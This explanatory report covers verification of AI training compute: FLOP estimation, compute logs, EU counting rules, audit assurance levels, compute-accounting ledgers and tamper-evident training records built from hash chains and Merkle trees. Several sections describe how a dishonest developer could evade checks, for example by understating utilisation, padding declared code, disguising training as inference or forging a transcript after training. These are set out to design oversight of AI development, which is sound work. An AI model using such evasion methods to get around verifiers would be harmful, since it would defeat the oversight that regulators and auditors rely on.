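# Built-in verification for AI training compute: records, hardware features and reasons to adopt them

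## What can be checked about a training run, and why preparation comes first

Verification of AI training means checking what an organisation did when it trained a model, using evidence that does not depend on the organisation's word. The developer, often called the prover in technical papers, trains the model and makes claims about the training. The verifier checks those claims and may be an auditor, a customer, an insurer, a regulator or a foreign government. Much of the work in the field concerns training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP).

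The EU's AI Act already uses one such number, a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, to identify models that pose a systemic risk. A regulator who applies it depends largely on the developer's own count. In the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a panel of independent scientists notes that EU, US and Chinese rules have developers report on their own systems, and judges that outside checks are still needed. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites the argument that the threshold would become obsolete because developers can now build strong reasoning models with a fraction of the compute that earlier ones took. That is a fair objection to using compute as a measure of danger, but whatever limit a lawmaker, a customer or a treaty sets, somebody still has to check whether a run stayed below it.

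Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) criticized ethics principles as non-binding and said outsiders could rarely tell whether an AI developer followed them. Their report, *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, grew out of an April 2019 workshop on expanding the tools for making and checking claims about AI development. They wanted developers to make verifiable claims, defined as "falsifiable statements for which evidence and arguments can be brought to bear" on whether they are true. Three of their ten recommendations directly concern training compute: adopt audit trails, build security features into AI chips, and have at least one laboratory measure the computing power behind a single project in great detail. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, turned this general aim into a design, with chips that occasionally log what they hold in memory, a stored record of every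 run, and a directory of who owns which chips. The field has since broadened, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) treats rules on models, data and code separately from rules on large-scale compute.

### How a large training run works

A model is stored as a very long list of numbers called weights. A random-number generator sets their initial values, and training then adjusts them. A large run takes weeks or months on a cluster of hundreds or thousands of specialised chips, such as Nvidia's H100, joined by a fast network. At each step, the software feeds the model a batch of examples from the training data, measures how wrong its predictions are, calculates how much each weight contributed to the error, and changes every weight slightly to reduce that error. A large run repeats this thousands or millions of times. A large model does not fit into one chip's memory, so each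 chip holds only part of the weights and exchanges results with other chips during training.

The software periodically saves a checkpoint, a copy of the current weights. A useful checkpoint normally also includes the state of the optimiser, the algorithm that uses running averages to set the size of each adjustment. A single checkpoint can take up terabytes. Retracing the run would require the checkpoints, the code and its settings, the batches in their original order, and the random seed, a short number that starts the random-number generator and so determines the starting weights.

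Shavit estimates that an H100 performs about 10^15 operations per second at 16-bit precision, or 8.6 × 10^19 a day. At that rate, a run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 116,000 chip-days, which is 10,000 chips for twelve days or about 320 chips for a year. Real clusters never reach the theoretical rate. At 40 per cent of it, 10,000 chips would need about a month.

### Hashes, commitments, signatures and attestations

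A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file. Changing a single character of the file changes the hash, and nobody can feasibly construct a different file with the same hash. To make a commitment, the developer hands over or publishes the hash at a known time, which fixes the contents of the file without revealing them. If a developer commits to its data order in March and opens the file to an auditor in October, the auditor can recompute the hash and compare it with the one from March. If they match, nobody has edited the file since then.

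A digital signature is a number computed from a message with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the owner of the secret key signed exactly that message. In attestation, a chip or other device signs a message that states its identity and the software it is running.

None of these guarantees that a statement is true. A developer can commit to a false log, but it cannot adjust its account afterwards. Shavit points out that this favours the verifier, who can keep some tests secret until the developer has committed, much as nuclear inspectors do not disclose all their methods. Attestation also has a weakness, because hardware security specialists generally assume that a person with unlimited physical access to a chip can defeat its protections, and the owner of a data centre has that access.

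### The claims, and why the last is the hardest

A verifier might want to check any of the following statements.

- "This model took less than 10^25 FLOP to train." The evidence is the length of the run, the number of chips and the size of the model.
- "The training text contained no code for exploiting security holes, and this is the program we ran." The verifier needs the data and the code, or a way to test them without seeing them.
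- "We trained in this order, with these settings." This covers, for instance, what share of the steps used reinforcement learning, in which a model makes attempts at tasks and learns from their scores.
- "The run ended before the rule came into force." Here everything hangs on dated commitments or on logs that the developer could not have written afterwards.
- "We carried out no other run of this size."

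Rules can combine these. In Shavit's example, if a model has had more than a set amount of reinforcement learning on writing code, its developer must keep the model's score on an agreed test below an agreed limit.

The developer can support the first four statements with a file, a log or a checkpoint, but it has no such evidence for the fifth, which is about an absence. Harack, Trager and colleagues point out in *Verification for International AI Governance* that a state can prove it has some AI capability by demonstrating it, but cannot demonstrate that no team anywhere in the country is doing a particular kind of work. Similarly, a developer could open the full record of every run it has declared and, as Shavit concedes, still not prove that it had trained nothing else. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) call this the completeness problem in *Frontier AI Auditing*. An auditor has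 to judge the information it receives and also whether anything important is missing from it.

Verifying a declared run also means verifying a negative claim, that no undeclared training came before it. Otherwise, a developer could report one long run as several short ones, each starting from the weights where the last left off, and each would fall below the threshold. The verifier therefore has to know that the model began from random weights. Shavit proposes requiring every run to start from a known random number generator and a short seed, so that anyone can recompute the starting weights.

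The fifth claim is tractable because chips are finite and each can do only so many operations in a day, whereas data and algorithms can be copied freely. Compute accounting therefore matches all the chip-hours a developer had available against its declared uses. Suppose a developer owns 20,000 H100s and a verifier examines 100 days of their use, or two million chip-days. If the verifier can match 1.95 million of those to declared work, 50,000 are left over. Even at the theoretical rate, they amount to about 4.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is too little for a hidden run of 10^25 FLOP. The unmatched chip-days from three such periods, however, would together be enough for one.

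The calculation is only as accurate as the total it starts from. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports, using data from the research organisation Epoch AI, that public sources have located the facilities housing 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. A determined search would find more, since Epoch looked only for large sites. Epoch could also name the companies that own 15.7 million of the chips, which still leaves hundreds of thousands to millions with no known owner. According to the paper, satellites reliably find facilities above 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. By the arithmetic above, a site at that limit could finish a 10^25 run in twelve days to a month. A developer can also rent capacity abroad. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), a fairly ambitious technical proposal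 for collecting raw evidence of what a cluster did, does not cover undeclared compute. The total is probably easier to establish for a single company than for a state, because there are records of the company's chip purchases, leases and cloud bills.

### Why preparation comes first

Six months after releasing a model, a developer that wants to prove how it trained the model may have only the final weights and most of the code. If nobody saved the order of the batches, the seed or the intermediate checkpoints, the developer cannot work them out from the finished model. Repeating the full training run would take as much compute as the original, and the new weights would not match the old ones, because small hardware-level variations make two runs diverge even when every input is the same. Checks that use less compute retrain only a short stretch between two neighbouring checkpoints and compare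 the result, so they only work if the developer saved those checkpoints.

When a developer commits to a training record matters as much as what the record contains. A hash published after a run shows only that the file existed by the publication date, so the developer could have taken as long as it wanted to invent a plausible history. Shavit allows for a developer willing to use more compute to forge a record than the real run took. As a defence, he suggests that the developer commit to its settings and data batches before training starts, when it cannot yet know what weights the run will produce or when a chip will log them. This works badly for reinforcement learning, where some of the data is generated during the run, and Shavit does not claim to have a fix. Developers would presumably have to commit to that data in instalments as it appears.

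Each checkpoint takes up terabytes, so developers have an ongoing reason to delete old ones. They should therefore decide how often to save checkpoints and how long to keep them when they design the training run, alongside batch size and learning rate.

Hardware takes longer still. Shavit noted in 2023 that buyers already held hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many without the security features his design needs, and that retrofitting them might be impossible. The UN Scientific Advisory Board expects sophisticated on-chip verification to take a few years to develop and to reach enough of the world's compute. Views among the experts behind that estimate range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to impossible. Harack and colleagues are more hopeful about purpose-built devices added to data centres, but they too think serious work must begin at least a year, and perhaps several, before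 full-scale checks. A developer can start keeping records with its next run but must wait for the hardware before it can use chip features.

### How dishonest a developer the check must withstand

How strong a check must be depends on whom it has to catch. A check that catches arithmetic slips may be useless against fraud, while one that withstands a government's hackers would be far too expensive if slips were the only concern. Shavit designs for what cryptographers call a covert adversary, in this case a developer that gains from breaking a rule but will do so only if it can still appear compliant. A check can deter such a developer without being unbeatable, as long as it makes discovery likely enough. Refusing to cooperate also counts as evidence against the developer.

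*Frontier AI Auditing* has a finer scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). Auditors look mainly for mistakes and negligence at the lower two levels, and also consider the possibility of deliberate deception at the upper two. Brundage and colleagues give rough cost estimates for each level, and their dates for the upper two depend on large investments beginning soon.

| Level | Length of engagement | Rough cost | Readiness, as judged in January 2026 |
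|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | $300,000–600,000 | Achievable, with early pilots done |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

If a company claims that training a model took less than 10^25 FLOP, an auditor at AAL-1 would get a written statement from the company, ideally with the calculation behind it, and could compare that with the documents supplied. This would expose a misplaced decimal point or a figure that contradicts the company's own paperwork, but not a lie, because auditors at this level largely take the company's statements at face value.

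An AAL-2 auditor sees samples of the training logs and records of how much compute each project received. It can recalculate the run's total compute, check that the chips assigned to the project could have supplied that much, and ask the engineers whether the model started from fresh weights. It can also test whether the model in the logs is the one on sale. But it still assumes that its samples are representative and that nobody is actively deceiving it, so an undisclosed earlier stage of training could go undetected.

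Under AAL-3, the auditor hardly relies on the company's word. The evidence is a committed training record that leads back to random starting weights, and compute accounting for all the company's chips. The auditor can re-run sampled stretches of the training record. Brundage and colleagues' example finding for this level reads in part: "compute accounting confirms no undisclosed runs exceeding the agreed threshold." An auditor could still reach a wrong conclusion if someone had tampered with the monitoring equipment or the chips, or if several parties had colluded.

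AAL-4 is for cases where the verifier suspects this. Chips would have to attest to what they ran, and laboratories would take sample chips apart to look for tampering. Separate audit teams would inspect sites at short notice, and staff who reported unaccounted compute could claim a bounty. Brundage and colleagues had agreements between the United States and China in mind, and considered AAL-4 infeasible at the time of writing.

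They recommend AAL-1 as a floor for frontier developers and AAL-2 as the near-term goal for the leading ones. But a developer that follows this advice and keeps only the records an AAL-2 auditor asks for won't have the evidence it needs if a customer or government later wants AAL-3 assurance about the same model. Keeping fuller records from the start lets a developer buy the cheaper audit now and the stricter one when somebody demands it.

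## Counting and logging training compute

A training record starts with a figure for how much compute the run used. No meter displays that figure today, so the developer has to estimate it, either from the size of the model and its training data or from the chips used and how long they ran.

### Counting from the model and from the hardware

Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To process one token, the chips use each weight for one multiplication and one addition, or two operations. Calculating how much each weight contributed to the error takes about four more. Training compute C is therefore roughly

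C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of weights, also called parameters, and D is the number of training tokens. The formula holds for dense models, which use all their weights for every token. It leaves out a cost that grows with the length of text a model takes in at once, which the European Commission (2025), in its guidelines on general-purpose AI models, considers negligible for large models. D includes repeats. One of the Commission's examples is a model that went through 61 billion tokens 164 times, which the formula treats as about 10 trillion tokens.

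The count from the hardware is

C = N × L × H × U

where N is the number of chips, L the time they ran in seconds, H their peak speed in operations per second, and U their utilisation, the average share of peak speed they achieved.

Meta published the figures needed for both counts of Llama 3.1 405B, which it released in 2024. Meta trained the model's 405 billion parameters on 15.6 trillion tokens, so the first formula gives 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion, or about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. That is nearly four times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Meta also reported 30.84 million hours of H100 time. At the H100's 16-bit peak of about 989 trillion operations per second, those hours would have produced 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP. The formula's total is about 35 per cent of that peak total, and this percentage is the utilisation.

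The two counts agree here only because the utilisation figure came from the count based on the model. Someone who knew only the chip-hours would have had to guess utilisation. The Commission assumes 50 per cent in its worked examples, which for Llama gives 5.5 × 10^25 FLOP, 45 per cent above the count based on the model. A developer that wants the hardware count to be an independent check should therefore measure utilisation during the run.

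A count of training compute based on utilisation also has to specify whether it uses model or hardware FLOP utilisation. Chips often lack the memory to keep every intermediate result of a training step, so they discard some and recalculate them later. Only hardware FLOP utilisation includes this recomputation. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) gives the example of a run that its operator declares as 10^25 FLOP although the chips performed 1.5 × 10^25.

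### What a compute log should contain

Most of the data needed to count training compute already exists. A job scheduler, the program that queues work on a cluster and assigns it to machines, typically records who submitted each job, which machines ran it, when it started and stopped, and whether it finished or crashed. GPU monitoring tools sample each chip's power draw, temperature, memory use and activity. The "GPU utilisation" on an ordinary monitoring screen usually means the share of time in which the chip was running anything. A chip can show 100 per cent on that measure while doing a third of the arithmetic it is capable of, so this is the wrong number to use for U in the formula.

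H100s also have built-in counters for operations, memory accesses and traffic between chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates them as weak evidence against a dishonest owner, because they were designed for debugging and are accessible through the chip's firmware. Counts signed by the hardware would be stronger evidence, but they require new chip features.

A usable log combines these readings with a few facts that only the developer knows.

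| Field | Usual source | What a verifier can check with it |
|---|---|---|
| Job number and run name | Scheduler, developer | Whether all the jobs in one run, at every site, add up to the declared total |
| Chip serial numbers | Monitoring tool | Whether any chip is missing, or appears in two jobs at once |
| Start, stop and exit status | Scheduler | Chip-hours, including those of crashed jobs |
| Utilisation and number format | Monitoring tool, training software | The count from the hardware |
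| Purpose, model size and tokens processed | Developer | The count from the model |
| Parent model | Developer | Whether the run continued from earlier weights or used another model's output |

The log includes the number format because an H100 does 8-bit arithmetic about twice as fast as 16-bit arithmetic. The same chip-hours can therefore produce about twice as many operations, and the European Commission counts all operations equally, regardless of precision.

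If the developer rents its chips, the cloud company already has a second copy of part of this log. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews with six commercial compute providers and a review of providers' privacy policies. Providers record the hardware and hours for billing, and customers can hardly alter those records. They also collect power and network readings to maintain their clusters, and some collect readings from individual chips. They generally cannot see the customer's code or data, so they do not directly know a job's purpose or parent model. An auditor can compare the two logs on chips and times but needs other evidence for the rest.

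This check is worth much less when the developer owns the data centre or belongs to the same company as the provider, as is true of several of the largest AI firms. In either case, an outside party should hold at least a daily hash of the log, chained to the previous day's hash, and the developer should keep the complete log. Scher and Thiergart think a registry detailed enough to replicate training runs is so sensitive that they would keep it encrypted except inside a data centre that both sides trust.

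### The European Commission's rules for counting

To decide whether a model has reached 10^25 FLOP, the Commission's July 2025 guidelines require a cumulative count of all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities. This includes pre-training (the long first stage on a very large body of data), fine-tuning (the shorter stages that follow), and generating synthetic data (training examples written by a model), unless that synthetic data is publicly accessible. If a developer merges existing sets of weights to build a model, or starts training from existing weights, the compute used to produce those weights counts too.

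Providers may leave out:

- evaluations and red-teaming, in which testers try to make the model misbehave
- research that improved the model only through what people learned from it, including synthetic-data experiments that failed and whose results the developer discarded
- the training of a parent model used in distillation, where a new model learns from an existing one's output
- the training of auxiliary models, such as a reward model that scores another model's answers
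- recomputation to save memory.

A provider can use either counting method but must document its assumptions and believe the result to be accurate to within 30 per cent of the figure it reports. It could therefore honestly estimate 8 × 10^24 FLOP for a run that used 1.04 × 10^25, which is over the threshold. The margin is reasonable for estimates made before training ends, when nobody knows the final length of the run, but generous for a completed run with a good log. The guess of 50 per cent utilisation for Llama would have put the estimate just outside the margin.

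A provider that meets the threshold has two weeks to notify the Commission's AI Office, as WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) explains. Under the guidelines, the Commission can demand information and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, from 2 August 2026. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would probably pass 10^25 FLOP within months, and that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the figure without getting a commitment. Mayer Brown (2026) dates the guidelines to 18 July 2026, exactly a year after the date in Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025). The later date could be a misprint or a revision, so anyone preparing an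 estimate may want to check for a newer text.

### Runs that are hard to count

When a machine fails mid-run, the software returns to the last checkpoint and repeats the steps since then. The chip-hours include the repeated work, but a count based on the final number of tokens does not. The guidelines don't mention crashes, so it is safer to count the repeated steps. If the developer abandons a whole run and keeps only what its engineers learned, the exclusion for research appears to apply, but the compute counts if a later model starts from the abandoned weights. This is one reason for the parent-model field, since a developer might reuse the weights a year after logging the run as abandoned.

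The European Commission counts the compute used to generate synthetic data, including samples the developer discards. If a model generates 100 samples and the developer trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts. Generating text takes only about two operations per parameter per token, because no weights change, but the total can still be large. If a developer uses a model of Llama's size to generate 10 trillion tokens and keeps a tenth of them, that takes 2 × 405 billion × 10 trillion, or 8.1 × 10^24 FLOP, which is most of the way to the threshold before training starts. The developer could remove all of this compute from its count by publishing the dataset. The Commission exempts public synthetic data because it may be indistinguishable from other public data. That is reasonable for text found on the web, but strange when the developer generated the data itself.

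Reinforcement learning is a bigger gap, because the guidelines don't cover how to treat the attempts that a model generates and then learns from. These attempts closely resemble private synthetic data, so a careful developer would include them all. The usual formula would miss much of the total because it counts only the weight updates. For example, if the developer updates the weights on only a quarter of the tokens the model generates, each token used takes six operations per parameter for the update and eight for generation (two for each of four tokens), so the formula would leave out 57 per cent of the compute. The hardware count would be too high if the developer reused the utilisation it measured in pre-training, because memory speed often limits text generation and the chips then do less arithmetic per hour.

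With distillation, a correct but low compute count can mislead a verifier about what a model can do. Training a student model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 7 × 10^23 FLOP, whether training its teacher took 10^24 or 10^26 FLOP. On a natural reading of the rules, the developer must count the compute the teacher used to generate any private training text, but not the compute used to train the teacher. To assess the student's capabilities, a verifier therefore also needs to know which model was the teacher.

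In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only some of the weights. The guidelines don't mention this design either, but their general method, which multiplies the number of passes by the operations in each pass, suggests counting only the active parameters. For a model with a trillion parameters, 50 billion of them active for each token, training on 15 trillion tokens comes to 4.5 × 10^24 FLOP if only active parameters are counted and 9 × 10^25 if all are. These figures fall on opposite sides of the EU's threshold, so a compute declaration should state both parameter counts.

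The compute used in a run split across sites is easy to add up with every site's log, but a cloud provider has only its own logs. Heim and colleagues worry about customers who train part of a model with one provider and continue with another, so that neither sees a reportable total. They suggest that providers also track how fast a customer uses compute, since a very high rate is suspicious even before the total is. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a related proposal, in which providers add up each customer's chip-hours and set warnings at fixed fractions of a legal threshold. Neither measure combines a customer's usage across rival providers. Doing so requires someone to collect the logs and the developer to use one run name everywhere.

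### Compute accounting with a worked ledger

All of this concerns runs that a developer declares. To look for undeclared runs, the verifier uses compute accounting. In Scher and Thiergart's version, the verifier subtracts from total compute only the declared uses it has confirmed.

Suppose a developer has 10,000 H100s and the verifier examines 90 days of their use, or 900,000 chip-days. At 40 per cent utilisation a chip-day yields about 3.5 × 10^19 FLOP, so a declared training run of 8 × 10^24 FLOP should have taken about 231,000 chip-days. The verifier confirms the chips' other uses from whatever records are suitable for each use.

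| Entry | Evidence | Chip-days |
|---|---|---|
| Available | Chip inventory, multiplied by 90 days | 900,000 |
| Declared training run of 8 × 10^24 FLOP | Training record, with samples re-run | −231,000 |
| Running models for customers | Request logs and bills | −240,000 |
| Small experiments | Scheduler log, with samples checked | −70,000 |
| Idle or under repair | Power readings and repair records | −45,000 |
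| Unexplained | None | 314,000 |

The unexplained chip-days could have produced about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, enough for a second run larger than the declared one and above the EU's threshold. This does not prove a violation. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* recommends a request for clarification first, then a focused investigation, and only later more intrusive checks or penalties.

This estimate depends heavily on the assumed utilisation of 40 per cent. If the declared run achieved only 35 per cent, it took about 265,000 chip-days and the gap shrinks to 280,000. At 40 per cent utilisation, those 280,000 chip-days would provide 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, just too little for a forbidden run. A developer with something to hide therefore has a reason to understate its utilisation. If it reports 20 per cent but achieves 40, half the chip time it attributes to the declared run is available for secret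 work.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes three ways of dealing with this, but none is ready to use. The verifier could assume that the developer ran everything efficiently and allow only the chip-hours an efficient run would need. This can make an honest developer look guilty. According to the paper, training runs commonly reach a model FLOP utilisation of around 50 per cent, and at that rate Llama 3.1 405B would have needed only 21.3 million of its 30.84 million GPU-hours. The other 9.5 million would have been enough for a hidden run of 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP. The verifier could instead assume the utilisation that similar clusters achieve in practice, or help the developer become more efficient.

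Another method is to estimate from physical measurements how many operations the chips performed and compare that with the declared number. Recomputation makes this comparison ambiguous. In Scher and Thiergart's example, the extra 0.5 × 10^25 operations could be ordinary recomputation or a secret project. The verifier can limit the ratio of performed to declared operations. Forbidding recomputation entirely would remove the ambiguity but make training substantially less efficient. The method suits inference (running a finished model) better, because inference does not normally involve recomputation.

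The third approach compares the pattern of power draw or data traffic with the pattern the declared work should produce. It would fail if a developer could do the work in fewer chip-hours while preserving the pattern, and nobody yet knows how hard that is.

Developers can also inflate the work they declare. A developer could declare a program padded with useless instructions, run a lean version and use the saved chip time for undeclared work. If its servers differ, it can more subtly misreport which server did which task. Suppose one server can do 100 units of task A or 200 of task B in a day, and a second can do 200 of A or 100 of B. The developer puts each server on the task it does best and gets 200 units of each, then declares the opposite assignment, which would yield only 100 of each. It has done all the work it declared, but has hidden another 100 units of each task. The remedy is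 to accept only declarations that show the hardware being used reasonably efficiently.

Small gaps can also add up to a large one. If a verifier tolerates a little unexplained time on known clusters and a small chance of undeclared clusters elsewhere, a developer could exploit both. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests leaving a buffer, for instance by setting the limit for each part at half the overall limit.

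### What power data and workload classification add

A chip draws considerably more power when it is working than when it is idle, so metering power is a good way to check ledger entries that list chips as idle. The verifier can meter the whole building, the power unit that feeds each server, or single chips. A building needs only a few standard meters, but the verifier then has to subtract the power used by cooling, ordinary processors and network equipment, and each subtraction adds error. Metering each chip avoids this but may require extra parts between thousands of chips and their power supplies. Server-level meters seem like a sensible compromise for counting active chip-hours. Someone would still have to seal the meters against tampering and inspect the site for hidden cables and unmetered generators.

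Turning energy into FLOP is much harder. The verifier would multiply the power draw at each moment by the number of operations the chip performs per unit of energy, and add up the results. But that efficiency depends on the number format, memory traffic, clock speed and cooling. Even the weather affects it, since Meta noticed while training Llama 3 that throughput varied by 1–2 per cent with the time of day. The same power reading may also correspond to quite different numbers of operations depending on whether the chip was training a model or serving customers. Nor can the verifier distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation, from power readings alone. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found no published study that measured how often power-based detection raises false alarms, and regulators should not base penalties on this method until such a study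 has been done.

Workload classification combines several such signals to guess what kind of job is running. Heim and colleagues expect a frontier training run to stand out because it uses tens of thousands of chips at a fairly constant rate, with regular traffic patterns between them and little traffic to the internet. Researchers have trained classifiers on a public dataset of more than 3,000 GPU jobs from MIT and reached 95 per cent accuracy across ten model designs. Heim and colleagues doubt that commercial clusters would show the same accuracy, because the researchers mostly ran the jobs themselves on a small range of hardware. Even at 95 per cent accuracy, a classifier would mislabel 500 of every 10,000 jobs, which is far too many to report to a regulator.

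Those tests also didn't include anyone trying to fool the classifier. Scher and Thiergart think a government could disguise training as inference by making it perhaps 20 per cent slower, which it could easily tolerate. They propose letting an inspector read the code once, confirm that the chips are running a permitted job, and record the power and network readings at the same time. Afterwards the inspector needs only the readings, and goes back to the code if they drift. This is far easier than recognising an unknown program from outside, but the inspector has to be sure that the chips are running the code shown, and must return whenever the developer changes its software substantially.

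They are more hopeful about restricting what the chips can do. Training a large model across many machines requires fast connections between them, but a group of about 128 chips can serve text to customers with only a slow link to the outside. If inspectors confirm that a group has only a slow link, they can conclude that it did not take part in a large training run without checking what it computed, so recomputation and padded code no longer matter for those chip-days. The limit would hinder serving images or video, and it will become less effective if developers learn to train well over slow connections.

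## Keeping a training record that can be checked later

In the worked ledger, the verifier accepted 231,000 chip-days for the declared run because the developer had a training record supporting them. Shavit calls such a record a training transcript. It contains the settings, the ordered data and the checkpoints. A record that has to settle a dispute needs a few more items.

### What to save

| Item | What the verifier loses without it |
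|---|---|
| Settings, such as the learning-rate schedule, batch size and number format | Any way to repeat a step, or to check what share of the steps used reinforcement learning |
| Random seeds | Proof that the initial weights were random, and the ability to repeat later random choices |
| Code, library versions and chip type | The ability to tell cheating from harmless differences in software |
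| Data batches, in order | The link between data and model, since a list of datasets doesn't show which documents the model saw, when or how often |
| Checkpoints with optimiser state | The option of repeating a short stretch instead of the whole run |
| Parent models | Assurance that the run did not continue an earlier, undeclared one |

A checkpoint that holds only the weights is a poor starting point for rerunning training, because a verifier who starts the optimiser's running averages from zero will get different weights after one step.

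Two releases of the same maths library may add the same numbers in a different order, and rounding then makes the sums differ slightly. If the developer didn't record which release it used, a verifier who finds a mismatch can't tell whether the software or the developer caused it. The simplest precaution is to save a container image, which packages all the software on the machine. In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) instead save the compiled program that the chips execute at each step. JAX and PyTorch, two common toolkits for training, can export this program in a form that depends only on its stated inputs, so a verifier can replay a step without side effects from the rest of the developer's code.

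After a crash, the record should keep the abandoned steps and note where the run restarted. Otherwise the job scheduler's log will show chip-hours that are missing from the training record.

### Hashing, chaining and lodging the record

A Merkle tree lets a developer prove something about part of a training record without revealing all of it. If the developer hashed the whole record as one file, proving anything about a part would require revealing the entire record. For a record with four data batches, a program hashes each batch to get h1, h2, h3 and h4. It joins h1 and h2 and hashes the pair to get h12, then makes h34 from h3 and h4 in the same way. Finally, it hashes h12 and h34 together to get the root of the tree.

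If the verifier later asks for batch 3, the developer hands over that batch, h4 and h12. The verifier hashes the batch, combines the result with h4 to get h34, combines that with h12, and compares the outcome with the root it received earlier. Changing one word of batch 3 would change the root. The developer keeps batches 1, 2 and 4 to itself. Each level of the tree halves the number of hashes, so with a million batches the developer has to supply only 20 hashes of 32 bytes each. The developer should also add a secret random number to each item before hashing it. Otherwise, someone who suspects that a particular document is in the record could hash the document and look for a match.

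The record grows for weeks, so the developer builds a new hash tree at regular intervals, such as at each checkpoint, over everything added since the last one. The developer then hashes the new root together with the previous entry, forming a hash chain in which altering one entry changes every entry after it. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) proposes a ledger in which each entry covers the step number, the documents in the batch, the model's test scores and a commitment to the new weights. If a model was trained from a parent model, the first entry of its record includes the last hash of the parent's record.

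Chaining alone offers little protection, because a developer that holds the only copy can edit the March entries and recompute all the later hashes in moments. *Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines* (2026) points out that anyone in charge of an ordinary log can remove, edit or regenerate entries after training. The developer therefore has to lodge the newest hash outside its own control, for example with an auditor or in a public append-only log. This takes very little storage, since a hash stays the same size however large the record grows. A public log also prevents the developer from showing one history to a regulator and another to a customer.

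The developer must submit the hash before anyone knows which parts of the record the verifier will check. If it knew in advance, it could do those parts honestly and make up the rest. *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) divides a run into short segments and has the developer commit to one root hash per epoch (one pass through the data). It then picks segments at random using a number that did not exist when the developer committed, such as the hash of the next block on a blockchain. The developer keeps the chosen segments and deletes the others. In tests, this cut checkpoint storage by a factor of 5 to 17 compared with keeping everything, but the largest model had only about 500,000 parameters and the ledger itself was not built.

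Nguyen and colleagues describe a weakness in their own scheme. If the verifier will pick ten segments in all and the tenth comes up halfway through the run, the developer knows that nobody will check the second half. They suggest giving every segment its own independent chance of selection, so that earlier picks reveal nothing about later ones. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) has the auditor sign the end of the chain before anyone reveals the random seed that selects the samples. That is safer, but the developer can't delete saved states during the run unless it can recreate them exactly.

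The entries must also form one continuous run that ends in the released model. Otherwise, a developer could commit to honest segments from one run and release a model from another. The verifier checks that the weights at the end of each segment have the same hash as those at the start of the next, and that the last hash matches that of the released model. It can do this for the entire run without seeing any weights.

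### Committing before the run

Suppose a developer has trained a model partly on code for exploiting security holes and wants to hide this. If it commits to its training record only after the run, it already knows the final weights and can forge a record that leads to them. It removes the forbidden files from the data list, replaces them with harmless text, and adjusts the checkpoints until each one seems to follow from the one before. A verifier who re-runs a segment has to tolerate small differences, so the forged record doesn't have to match exactly. Nguyen and colleagues cite attacks that produce passable records with less compute than honest training.

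A developer that commits to its data order and settings before training can't start from a set of final weights and invent a record that leads to them. Those choices determine the final weights, apart from rounding differences, and the developer can find out what the weights are only by doing the training. It could carry out the declared run and train a second model in secret, but the record would lead to the first model's weights, so the second model's hash would not match.

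Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues write the commitment as

h = H( H(specification) ‖ MerkleRoot(dataset) ‖ MerkleRoot(w₀) )

where H is the hash function, ‖ means joining two values end to end, and w₀ is the initial weights. The specification describes one complete training step in machine-readable form and stays private. *OVIG* (2026), a protocol that posts its commitments on a blockchain, also fixes the optimiser, batch size, preprocessing and stopping rule. Both sides can then work out the order of the batches before training starts.

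Developers don't know all this in advance, so Nguyen and colleagues let the trainer experiment freely and post a "blueprint" only for an attempt it wants verified. The ledger keeps the blueprints of rejected attempts. This works for experiments that are cheap to repeat, but a developer is not going to restart a $100 million run because an engineer lowered the learning rate in week five. It should instead commit to an amendment before the first step it affects, and give the reason. A few amendments do little harm, but amending the plan every few hours removes almost all the protection of committing beforehand.

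### How much storage a record needs

At 16-bit precision each weight takes two bytes, so one snapshot of a model with 405 billion parameters is about 810 GB, and 100 snapshots are 81 TB. Checkpoints that include optimiser state are larger. Adam, a widely used optimiser, keeps two running averages per weight, usually at 32-bit precision, and the software normally keeps a 32-bit copy of the weights as well. Each checkpoint then takes 12 bytes per weight, or about 4.9 TB, six times the size of a weights-only snapshot.

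For a run of one million steps, the options look like this.

| What the developer keeps | Number of copies | Storage |
|---|---|---|
| All training text (15.6 trillion tokens at 4 bytes each) | 1 | 62 TB |
| 16-bit weights from the latest 100 steps | 100 | 81 TB |
| A full checkpoint every 10,000 steps | 100 | 486 TB |
| A full checkpoint every 1,000 steps | 1,000 | 4,900 TB |
| 16-bit weights from every step | 1,000,000 | 810,000 TB |

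The complete training text takes up no more storage than 13 full checkpoints, so a developer has little excuse for losing it. The law may sometimes require the developer to delete particular documents. The Merkle tree would still cover the remaining batches, but nobody could re-run the steps that used the deleted text.

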